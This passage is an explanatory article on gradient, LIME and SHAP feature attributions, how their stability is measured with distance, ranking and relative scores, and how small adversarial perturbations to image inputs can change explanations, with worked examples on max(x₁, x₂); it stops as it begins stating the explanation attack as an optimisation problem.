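# SHAP, LIME and gradient-based explanations under adversarial perturbation: what comparative studies show

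## How the three kinds of explanation work and how their inputs are perturbed

A trained machine-learning model turns an input, such as a medical scan or the fields of a loan application, into a prediction. Most modern models use too many calculations for a person to find the reason for a prediction by reading through them. Explanation methods try to supply a reason afterwards. Many produce a feature attribution, which is a list of numbers showing how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. A feature can be a column in a table, a word, a pixel or a patch of pixels.

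The dominant families of explanation method are gradient methods, LIME and SHAP. Gradient methods use the derivative of the model's output with respect to its input. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) samples points around the input and fits a simple linear model to the predictions there. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) estimates Shapley values, which come from a game-theory rule for dividing a payoff among players. All three return a list of scores for the input features, but the scores don't measure quite the same quantity. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many of the disagreements among methods to choices that users rarely see, such as what replaces a missing feature and which neighbouring inputs count as near.

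Stability, also called robustness, is how little an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. If a bank's model rejects two applicants who differ only by ten dollars in income, and the explanation attributes one rejection to income and the other to age, an auditor has some reason to doubt the explanation. Stability differs from faithfulness, which is how well an attribution reflects what the model relies on. For example, a method that gave every feature the same score on every input would be perfectly stable but would provide no information about the model.

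In the formulas, f is the model's output (for a classifier, the score or probability of one class), x is the input, M is the number of features, and φᵢ is the attribution to feature i.

### Gradient methods

The simplest attribution is the derivative itself. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it for image classifiers and called the result a saliency map:

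saliencyᵢ(x) = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|

A forward pass through the network gives the class score, and one backward pass gives the derivative of that score with respect to every pixel. The method takes the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images, keeps the largest value among the three channels. By a first-order Taylor expansion, the network behaves roughly like a linear model near the input x, with these derivatives as its weights, so a large value marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot.

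Gradient × Input multiplies the signed derivative by the feature's own value:

φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this as a first-order estimate of how setting the input to zero would change the output. For a linear model, it is exactly the weight times the value, which most people would accept as that feature's contribution. But if an image encoding stores black as 0, a black ball on a white background can never receive any credit.

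Both formulas use only the slope at x, and the slope can vanish for a feature that plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature case, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the feature accounts for the whole output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, accumulates gradients along a straight line that starts from a baseline x′, a reference input that stands in for absent features:

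IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Software approximates the integral with a sum. It computes the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line, averages the gradients and multiplies the result by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% of the integral in most cases, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. The exact attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, so developers can check whether they took enough points by comparing the sum of the approximate attributions with that difference.

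The choice of baseline can change the attributions that Integrated Gradients produces. Sarpong and Commey work through the example of f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives ½. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature receives 0 and the second receives 1, because only the second changes along the path from baseline to input. Both results are valid because each compares the input with a different baseline.

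Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, took on the speckled look of raw saliency maps, which they put down to derivatives that fluctuate over distances too small to see. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input n times, computes the gradient each time and averages:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ ∇f(x + noise), with noise drawn from a Gaussian of standard deviation σ

The SmoothGrad paper judged its results by eye, settled on noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and found little gain beyond 50 samples. Averaging over noisy copies of the input also works with Integrated Gradients. Some papers average absolute values instead of signed gradients, but only the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model.

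### LIME

LIME needs no derivatives. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed it to explain any classifier using only its predictions. LIME first recodes the input as a list of on/off values, each recording whether a word is present or absent, or whether a patch of similar pixels is visible or greyed out.

1. Switch off a random selection of features, and repeat this N times to get N altered inputs z.
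2. Run the model on each altered input and record the prediction f(z).
3. Give each altered input a weight that falls with its distance D from the original, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).
4. Fit a linear model g to the switches by minimising Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², keeping at most K features.

The coefficients of g, the simple model LIME fits to the altered inputs, are the attribution. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop; explaining a prediction of an image network took about ten minutes. Because the altered inputs are random, two runs on the same input can give different explanations, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting a LIME explanation introduces uncertainty that users tend to overlook.

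LIME is more closely related to gradient-based methods than the labels suggest. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) analyses a simplified LIME for continuous features. This version draws points from a Gaussian centred on x, weights them equally and fits an ordinary linear regression. It does not limit the number of features, and it skips the step in which LIME's software, by default, sorts numeric features into bins. The paper proves that this version and SmoothGrad have the same expected attribution when they use the same Gaussian. For feature i, that attribution is the covariance between the feature and the model's output, divided by the Gaussian's variance, σ². The result needs many samples to hold in practice, and it does not cover LIME as most people run it.

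### SHAP

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 for cooperative games. Each player receives the average of what they add on joining, taken over all the orders in which the players could arrive. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, were not the first to treat features as players and the prediction as the payoff, but their framework made the idea standard:

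φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is what feature i adds to S.

SHAP values depend on v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are present. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the known features. In practice, they approximate it by treating features as independent and filling in the missing ones from background data or a single baseline. Some of the resulting inputs are off-manifold points, which are combinations of feature values unlike any real data.

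The other difficulty is cost, since 20 features already make more than a million sets. KernelSHAP gets round this with a regression. It picks some of the sets, fills in the absent features, runs the model on each result and fits a linear model, much as LIME does, but with the weights

π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where s is the number of features in S and C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. The fit must also make the attributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline output. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with every set included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. For four features the weight is 0.25 for sets of one or three and 0.125 for sets of two, so nearly empty sets count as much as nearly full ones. LIME's weights, in contrast, fall as more features go missing.

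*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presents TreeSHAP, a method that explains models made of decision trees without sampling. One walk down a tree gives v(S). At a split on a feature in S, the walk follows the branch that the input takes. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that went that way. Repeating the walk for every S would take on the order of T × L × 2ᴹ steps for T trees with up to L leaves. TreeSHAP instead processes all the sets together, tracking what proportion of the sets of each size reaches each branch. This reduces the number of steps to the order of T × L × D², where D is the maximum depth. A model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain. TreeSHAP also has an "interventional" variant that fills in the features outside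 S from background data, as KernelSHAP does. The two variants give different numbers when features are correlated.

| Method | Access it needs | Typical work per explanation | Random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, Gradient × Input | Gradients | One backward pass | No |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients, a baseline | 20 to 300 gradients | No |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | About 50 gradients | Yes |
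| LIME | Predictions only | Often thousands of predictions | Yes |
| KernelSHAP | Predictions only, background data | One prediction per set and background row | Yes, unless it uses every set |
| TreeSHAP | The trees themselves | One pass through the trees | No |

Gradient methods are not useful for explaining tree models, because a tree's output is constant between its thresholds and its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere.

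### One function and two nearby inputs

The two-feature function f = max(x₁, x₂), an operation that many image networks contain, is enough to show the differences. The baseline is (0, 0), and the inputs are A = (1.01, 1.00) and B = (0.99, 1.00). x₁ falls by 0.02 from A to B, and the output falls from 1.01 to 1.00.

| Method | Attribution at A | Attribution at B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
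| Gradient × Input | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| SHAP | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.495, 0.505) |
| SmoothGrad or idealised LIME, σ = 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) |

The maximum of two features changes only with the larger one, so the gradient switches completely from one feature to the other between A and B. Integrated Gradients also switches completely, even though it averages gradients over a whole path, because x₁ exceeds x₂ at every point on the line from (0, 0) to A, and x₂ exceeds x₁ on the way to B. The function's sharp corner does not cause the switch. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that Integrated Gradients on networks with max functions agrees with Integrated Gradients on smooth approximations to them.

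At A, adding x₁ first raises the output by 1.01 and adding it after x₂ raises it by 0.01, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.51. Adding x₂ first raises the output by 1.00 and adding it after x₁ changes nothing, so its SHAP value is 0.50. KernelSHAP gives the same values here because two features form only four subsets, and it can use all of them. Interventional TreeSHAP would also give these values for any tree that matched the maximum at the four corresponding points.

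SmoothGrad adds noise of width 0.1, which is much larger than the gap of 0.01 between the features. At A, x₁ remains larger in about 53% of draws, and each of those draws contributes a gradient of (1, 0). The idealised LIME gives the same explanation as SmoothGrad, by the theorem of Agarwal and colleagues.

### When a changed explanation is a fault

Both the gradient and SHAP are correct here, so the table doesn't show that SHAP is better. The gradient measures the effect of small changes. Near A, a small change in x₂ has no effect on the output, so the gradient correctly gives all the weight to x₁, and near B it correctly gives all the weight to x₂. SHAP measures the much larger change of removing a feature altogether. Either feature can keep the maximum near 1 without the other, so a nearly even split is correct for SHAP.

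The original papers disagree over which answer is preferable. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients credits x₁ with the whole output, while the Shapley rule gives each feature half, and they call the preference "somewhat subjective". Lundberg and Lee asked members of the public about a similar problem, in which three men answer five, four and zero questions correctly and together win $5, an amount set by the best score. The Shapley rule pays them $3, $2 and $0, whereas Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline would give the first man all $5. People's answers matched SHAP much better than the other methods tested, LIME and DeepLIFT (a relative of the gradient methods). This is evidence about what people find natural, not about what a network computes.

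A changed explanation is a fault only if the model's reasoning stayed the same. If a small perturbation moves the input into a region where the network relies on different features, a faithful attribution has to change too. An unchanged predicted class doesn't show that the reasoning stayed the same, because a network can reach the same label in several ways. There is also no independent record of the reasoning to check against. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could find no experiment that separated errors in the model from errors in the attribution method. In their survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) attribute the fragility of image explanations fundamentally to the vulnerability of the networks themselves.

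### Three tests that share the name "robustness"

Papers use "robustness" to describe the results of quite different experiments. In a random-noise test, the researcher adds small random changes to an input, recomputes the attribution and measures how much it changed. The noise imitates errors such as rounding and sensor error. The test can easily miss the worst case, because a random change to an input with thousands of features is unlikely to be the most damaging one.

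An explanation attack deliberately searches for a small input change that alters the attribution as much as possible while the predicted class stays the same. Baniecki and Biecek credit the first such attack to *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017). Starting from the original image, the attack repeatedly computes the direction in which the explanation changes fastest and moves every pixel a small step that way, while limiting the total change and keeping the label the same. On two standard image datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, it produced pairs of images that people could not tell apart and that had the same label but dramatically different attributions. It worked against saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Later attacks worked without access to the model's internals.

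A prediction attack, the older and better-known kind of adversarial example, makes a small change to the input to alter the predicted class, regardless of the effect on the attribution. Some studies compare explanations before and after such an attack. A large difference between them is weak evidence of instability, because the model's output has changed and the explanation should arguably change too. The comparison also depends on whether the researcher explains the original class or the new one after the attack.

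The step from A to B could belong to any of these tests. If a classifier returns "yes" when max(x₁, x₂) exceeds 0.5, both inputs get the same answer, so a step chosen to change the gradient is an explanation attack. With a threshold of 1.005, the same step changes the answer, which makes it a prediction attack. If a faulty sensor caused the 0.02 change, the step is noise rather than an attack.

Separately from all this, a model's owner can build a model whose LIME and SHAP explanations mislead.

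### How large a perturbation may be

Each test needs a limit on the change it makes. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change to the input that a test allows, and a norm defines what "large" means. For a change δ = (δ₁, …, δ_M) the usual norms are:

- L∞, the largest single |δᵢ|, so that every feature may move by up to ε at once;
- L2, the ordinary straight-line distance √(Σ δᵢ²);
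- L1, the sum of all the |δᵢ|;
- L0, the number of features that change at all, by any amount.

From A to B the change is (−0.02, 0), which measures 0.02 in L∞, L2 and L1 and 1 in L0. On images, the norms can give very different sizes for the same change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. If they run from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every number shift by up to eight brightness levels, which can add up to an L2 distance of about 12.2. Turning one black pixel white has an L2 size of only 1.7, but its L∞ size is 1, more than thirty times that budget. Changes described as "imperceptible" in two papers may therefore have been held to quite different limits.

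In tabular data, ε means little unless the features share a scale, because a change of 1 in age isn't comparable to a change of 1 in annual income. A categorical feature such as marital status cannot change by 0.02, so the researcher must decide whether to let it change to another category or keep it fixed.

The budget ε is also distinct from the noise that some methods add. SmoothGrad's σ sets how widely it samples around the input being explained, while ε sets how far the tester moves that input. In the example, σ was 0.1, five times the size of the step, and the attribution barely changed. With σ at 0.001, SmoothGrad's attribution would change almost exactly from (1, 0) to (0, 1), as the raw gradient did.

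## How a change in an explanation is scored

Every stability test, whether it uses noise or an attack, produces two attributions, φ(x) for the original input and φ(x + δ) for the input changed by δ. A score reduces the difference between these two lists of numbers to a single value. Some scores measure how far the attributions moved, and others measure how much their order changed. The same two explanations can be almost identical on one score and completely reversed on another.

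### Scores based on distance

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, introduced the local Lipschitz estimate. It is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input, among all inputs within a distance ε:

L(x) = max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂, over all δ with 0 < ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars with a 2 stand for the L2 distance. A lower value means a more stable explanation, and a value of 5 means that for some nearby input the attribution changed five times as much as the input did. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the maximum with an optimiser, allowing 200 function calls for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. A search can only find a lower bound on the true maximum, so a shorter search tends to make a method look more stable. For data with categorical features, they compared each test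 example with its real neighbours in the test set instead of searching.

The ratio has no natural scale. The two researchers say that no single value is ideal, and they use the ratio only to compare methods. Even these comparisons need care, because a gradient is in units of output per unit of input, while a SHAP value is in units of output. The ratio may also have no upper limit. For example, the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1) at the line x₁ = x₂, and two inputs on either side of that line can be arbitrarily close together.

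Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, point out that the same thing happens with gradients of networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Their own score, max-sensitivity, leaves out the division:

max-sensitivity(x) = max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

A lower score again means a more stable explanation, and the score is finite as long as the attributions are. But it depends on the radius r, and a method whose attributions are all ten times smaller gets a score ten times lower. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) therefore scales every attribution to length 1 before comparing methods. This removes the advantage of small attributions, but it also hides any change that scales all the attributions by the same factor.

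The term "Max Sensitivity" doesn't always refer to the same measure. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, uses it for the change in scaled attributions divided by the size of the input change, which is a Lipschitz estimate.

### Scores based on ranking

Many users look only at the few most important features, so attack papers often score the order of the features. If Sₖ(x) is the set of the k features with the largest attributions, then

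top-k intersection = |Sₖ(x) ∩ Sₖ(x + δ)| / k

A score of 1 means both top-k lists contain the same features, and 0 means they share none. The order within the top k doesn't affect the score. A feature that slips from place k to place k + 1 lowers the score as much as one that falls to the bottom. *Ranking Under Uncertainty* (2012) shows that this sharp cut-off makes the overlap much more sensitive to noise than Kendall's correlation, described below. Some studies, such as *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025), use Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists. If two top-10 lists share five features, the intersection score is 0.5 and the Jaccard score is 0.33.

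Rank correlations use the whole list. With rᵢ and sᵢ as the ranks of feature i before and after the change, and M features,

Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ (rᵢ − sᵢ)² / [M(M² − 1)]

Kendall's τ = (C − D) / [M(M − 1)/2]

where C counts the pairs of features that kept their order and D the pairs that swapped. Both formulas assume that there are no ties. Both scores run from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one, with values near 0 for unrelated rankings. Their weakness is that all the features count equally. On an image with 150,000 inputs, a reshuffling of pixels with almost no attribution can pull the correlation down even though nobody looking at the heat map would notice.

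Readers also need to check which version of Kendall's score a paper uses. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes the score as the proportion of pairs that two rankings put in the same order. On that scale, unrelated rankings score about 0.5.

### Scores relative to the model's behaviour

A faithful explanation should change when the model's reasoning changes, but a Lipschitz estimate counts any such change as instability. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a small network trained on points arranged in circles. Some slightly altered inputs kept their predicted class, but their internal representations moved far from those of the original inputs and resembled those of the other class.

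They propose three scores with the same numerator, which is the proportional change in the attribution:

relative stability = max ‖(φ(x + δ) − φ(x)) / φ(x)‖ / max(‖change‖, c)

The division by φ(x) is feature by feature, and c is a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero. The maximum covers a sample of neighbours with the same predicted class, 50 per input in their experiments. The "change" differs between the three scores:

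- relative input stability uses the proportional change in the input, δ/x;
- relative representation stability uses the proportional change in the values of one of the network's internal layers;
- relative output stability uses the change in the logits, the raw class scores before the model converts them into probabilities.

Despite the names, a higher value means a *less* stable explanation.

The proportional numerator makes it possible to compare methods whose attributions differ greatly in size, which the absolute scores allow only after rescaling. But it becomes enormous when an original attribution is close to zero, and it is undefined when one equals zero. Relative input stability has the same problem when a feature's original value is zero, as it often is for binary features. Relative representation stability requires access to the network's internals and depends on the choice of layer.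 Relative output stability uses an absolute change in its denominator, so multiplying all the logits by ten divides the score by ten.

The three scores aren't comparable with one another either. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues found that the median relative input stability was lower than the other two medians for every explanation method they tested, which they attributed to the size of the input differences. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) accounts for the model's behaviour earlier, by choosing neighbours that the model handles similarly.

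### One change, several verdicts

Moving the input from A = (1.01, 1.00) to B = (0.99, 1.00) for the function max(x₁, x₂) shows how far the scores can disagree. The table also includes cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two attributions, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

| Score for the step from A to B | More stable when | Gradient | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | SHAP |
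|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance between attributions | lower | 1.41 | 0.080 | 0.016 |
| Lipschitz ratio | lower | 71 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Relative input stability | lower | undefined | 8.1 | 1.6 |
| Relative output stability | lower | undefined | 16 | 3.1 |
| Cosine similarity | higher | 0 | 0.994 | 0.9998 |
| Top-1 intersection | higher | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spearman and Kendall | higher | −1 | −1 | −1 |

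On the distance scores, SHAP is about 90 times as stable as the gradient. On the ranking scores, all three methods get the worst possible result, because the top feature changes from x₁ to x₂ in each case. SHAP's attributions move by at most 0.015, which is enough to swap their order because they start at 0.51 and 0.50.

Which score matters depends on how people will use the explanation. A lender that has to give a rejected applicant one main reason would send a different letter after the swap, but an engineer looking at the two SHAP bar charts would find them practically the same.

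Near-ties like this one make any ranking fragile. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) address a related problem, the randomness of methods such as LIME, by running a method 50 times on the same input and measuring how much the features' attributions overlap across runs. Their score, k-stability, is the largest k for which every pair of features in the top k is separated by at least a chosen threshold, so higher is better. The score can't detect the swap in the example, because an exact SHAP calculation gives 0.51 and 0.50 on every run and the two features therefore count as perfectly separated.

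### Worst case or average

The Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity measure the worst change found. Average-sensitivity, which *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) lists among the popular scores, averages over random changes.

The maximum and average change in an explanation can differ greatly. For example, the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) at (1.03, 1.00) is (1, 0). If each feature moves at random by up to 0.02, about 3% of the moves carry the input across the line x₁ = x₂ and change the gradient to (0, 1), while the rest leave it unchanged. Measured by Euclidean distance, the largest change is 1.41 and the average is 0.04. The average better describes the effect of sensor noise, while the maximum better describes what an attacker could do.

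Most reported maxima come from random samples. In this example, ten random moves, the number that *FRInGe* uses, would miss the switch 73% of the time, and fifty would miss it 20% of the time. The Lipschitz ratio of 71 in the table also comes from a single step. The nearest input across the line is 0.007 from A, so a full search would put the gradient's estimate at about 200, compared with 5.6 for SmoothGrad and 1.1 for SHAP.

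### When a small shift counts as a total change

Suppose a heat map of a 28 by 28 image highlights a vertical line of 20 pixels, and after a perturbation the line moves one pixel to the right. A person would say the explanation hadn't changed, but the top-20 intersection is 0, and Spearman's correlation, corrected for ties, is about −0.03. The L2 distance is the same as if the line had moved to the other side of the image.

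In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) argue that this flaw has made explanations look more fragile than they are. They tested mainly Integrated Gradients, on ImageNet and four smaller image datasets, and perturbed the images in three ways. Two were attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues. The top-k attack reduces the importance of the pixels that were originally most important, and the centre attack moves the heat map's centre of mass as far as possible. The third was random noise that raised or lowered every pixel by the maximum allowed. This maximum, the L∞ budget, was 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and 8/255 for Flower (photographs of flowers).

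They propose scores called LENS, short for "locality-sensitive", which accept near misses. If N_w(S) is the set of all pixels within w rows and columns of a pixel in S, then

w-LENS-precision = |Sₖ(x) ∩ N_w(Sₖ(x + δ))| / k

w-LENS-recall = |N_w(Sₖ(x)) ∩ Sₖ(x + δ)| / k

Precision is the share of original top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby, and recall is the share of new top pixels that have an original one nearby. Both equal 1 for the shifted line with w = 1. For rank correlations, the researchers first average each pixel's attribution with those of its neighbours.

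These are the average results for Integrated Gradients on normally trained models:

| Dataset | Perturbation | Top-k intersection | LENS-precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (k = 100, w = 1) | Top-k attack | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| | Centre attack | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| | Random noise | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Fashion-MNIST (k = 100, w = 1) | Top-k attack | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| | Centre attack | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| | Random noise | 0.54 | 0.95 |
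| Flower (k = 1,000, w = 2) | Top-k attack | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| | Centre attack | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| | Random noise | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On Fashion-MNIST, random noise looks slightly more damaging than the centre attack under the standard score, but this isn't a general rule. On Flower, noise left 82% of the top pixels in place, compared with 18% for the top-k attack, and the attack still did much more damage than noise when near misses counted. Ghorbani and colleagues also found their attacks far more effective than noise on ImageNet, even though noise of eight brightness levels left less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in common. They noted that the noise barely changed the overall shape of the heat maps, and that the movement of the centre of mass matched visible change better than top-k intersection or rank correlation did.

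The high LENS values also call for some caution, because widening the neighbourhood can only raise the score. On a Fashion-MNIST image of 784 pixels, the 3 by 3 squares around 100 top pixels contain up to 900 positions. The squares overlap a great deal in practice because top pixels cluster, but two unrelated maps could still score well. A LENS value is easier to interpret when compared with the value for maps of two different images.

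Kamath and colleagues also suggest choosing top pixels that are spread out, by ruling out the neighbours of each pixel already chosen. With random noise on ImageNet and a normally trained ResNet-50, the choice of score changed the order of the methods:

| Method | Top-k intersection | With near misses (w = 3) | With near misses and spread-out pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
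| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The simple gradient goes from first to last, although the final differences are tiny.

The researchers tested which score matches human judgement by showing people pairs of heat maps, one from an original image and one from its perturbed version. They report that 70% of the answers agreed with LENS and 30% with top-k intersection. This is weak support for LENS, because they counted an answer in its favour if the person thought the maps were the same, found them different but both relevant to the image, or preferred the perturbed map. Only a preference for the original map counted for top-k intersection.

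Synonyms cause a similar problem in text. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compares the LIME explanations for a description of symptoms before and after changing "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". The similarity was 0.10 on the paper's Kendall score, 0.50 on Spearman, 0.72 on Jaccard and 0.90 on a weighted Jaccard. In a larger test on two datasets, an attack succeeded if the similarity fell below a threshold, which ranged from 30% to 60%. Attacks guided by the Kendall score succeeded 95% to 100% of the time, and those guided by weighted Jaccard succeeded at most 14% of the time.

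The paper's Kendall formula counts the positions where the two lists have different words, so one new word at the top can push every other word out of place. The Kendall result therefore doesn't apply to the usual Kendall correlation. Burger and colleagues propose versions of the scores that give partial credit for synonyms, much as LENS does for neighbouring pixels.

### Why stability needs a second score

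A method that gives the same explanation for every input gets perfect stability scores but reveals nothing about the model. If a method explained every loan decision with 0.7 for income and 0.3 for age, its Lipschitz estimate, max-sensitivity and relative scores would all be 0, and its top-k intersection and rank correlations would all be 1. Yeh and colleagues make this argument about max-sensitivity. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that a tight limit on the Lipschitz ratio also keeps an explanation from changing much when a small input change alters the prediction. The paper recommends maximising robustness subject to a faithfulness constraint.

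Some real explanations are partly constant in this sense. Yeh and colleagues replaced the last layer of a trained image network with random values and compared the explanations before and after. For the gradient, Integrated Gradients and their smoothed versions, the rank correlation between the two was 0.10 to 0.18 with signed attributions, but 0.57 to 0.62 with absolute values, which saliency maps use. Much of an absolute-value map therefore stays the same when the last layer's learned weights are removed.

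Their faithfulness score, infidelity, tests whether the attributions predict what happens to the output after a substantial change I to the input, such as the removal of a patch of the image:

infidelity = average of [I · φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

The dot product I · φ(x) is the drop in output that the explanation predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better. An all-zero explanation has perfect max-sensitivity, but its infidelity is the average squared change in the output.

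Stability and faithfulness don't have to conflict. On MNIST, SmoothGrad reduced the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On CIFAR-10, with the gradient multiplied by the input, max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15 while infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94. The researchers credit these gains to modest smoothing. Averaging over a wide enough region would give nearby inputs almost the same explanation, however much the model's output differed between them.

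The explanation with the best infidelity score depends on the choice of I. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient is optimal if I is a tiny change to one feature. If I removes sets of features with the same weights as KernelSHAP, the optimal explanation multiplied by the input gives the Shapley values, and SHAP scored best when they ran that test. A study that measures infidelity with only one kind of change may therefore be biased towards one method.

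## Why gradient explanations change under small perturbations

Most image networks contain ReLU units. For a given image, each unit is either on and passes its input through, or off and outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, the network behaves as a linear function, f(x) = w · x + b, whose gradient is the constant w. The network consists of many such linear pieces joined together, and the gradient jumps at the border between two pieces.

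The gradient of max(x₁, x₂) changes abruptly at the border x₁ = x₂. The function equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), a network with a single ReLU unit. At A = (1.01, 1.00), the unit is on and adds (1, −1) to the gradient of x₂, which is (0, 1), giving (1, 0). At B = (0.99, 1.00), the unit is off and the gradient is (0, 1). The output barely changes from A to B because the unit's value is close to zero at both points. An attacker can therefore change the gradient a great deal while hardly changing the prediction. In a large network, every unit has its own borders, so a small change to every pixel can move an image across many of them at once.

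### How curvature sets the speed of the change

Some networks use smooth units instead, and their gradients turn gradually. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU:

softplus_β(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + exp(βz))

With a large β the bend at zero is almost as sharp as ReLU's, and with a small β it is gentle. The Hessian H, the matrix of the output's second derivatives, determines how fast the gradient turns:

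∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ

The table shows the effect of replacing the ReLU unit in max(x₁, x₂) with softplus. The curvature column gives the largest factor by which the Hessian can stretch a small step, which is β/2 for this function.

| Unit | Gradient at A | Gradient at B | Largest curvature | Gradient at (1.5, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | unlimited | (1, 0) |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 50 | (1.00, 0.00) |
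| Softplus, β = 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 5 | (0.99, 0.01) |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.5 | (0.62, 0.38) |

Smaller values of β make the gradient change less between A and B, but they also make it describe the true maximum less accurately, as the last column shows. At (1.5, 1.0), a small change in x₂ has no effect on the true maximum, yet with β = 1 the smoothed gradient assigns x₂ more than a third of the attribution.

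Ghorbani and colleagues used the Hessian to explain why explanations of image classifications are so easy to change. Their example is a model with one smooth unit, f(x) = g(w · x), whose gradient is g′(w · x) × w. A perturbation δ changes every feature's attribution by the same proportion, (w · δ) × g″/g′. If an attacker moves each feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w · δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For equal weights with an L2 length of 1, that sum is the square root of the number of features. This is about 55 for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, so the same ε has seven times the effect on the larger image.

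The one-unit model explains why a small perturbation can have a large effect on the attributions, but not the observed changes in heat maps. Its attributions all grow or shrink together, so their ranking stays the same. The ranking can change only in a network that combines units with different weights. The one-unit model also has only one fragile direction, in which the explanation and the prediction change together. In deeper networks, the direction that most changes the explanation can differ from the one that most changes the prediction, so an attack can change the explanation without changing the label. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between these two directions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and describe them as orthogonal.

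### The explanation attack as an optimisation problem

In the notation used so far, the attack solves this problem:

maximise D(φ(x), φ(x + δ)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted class for x and x + δ

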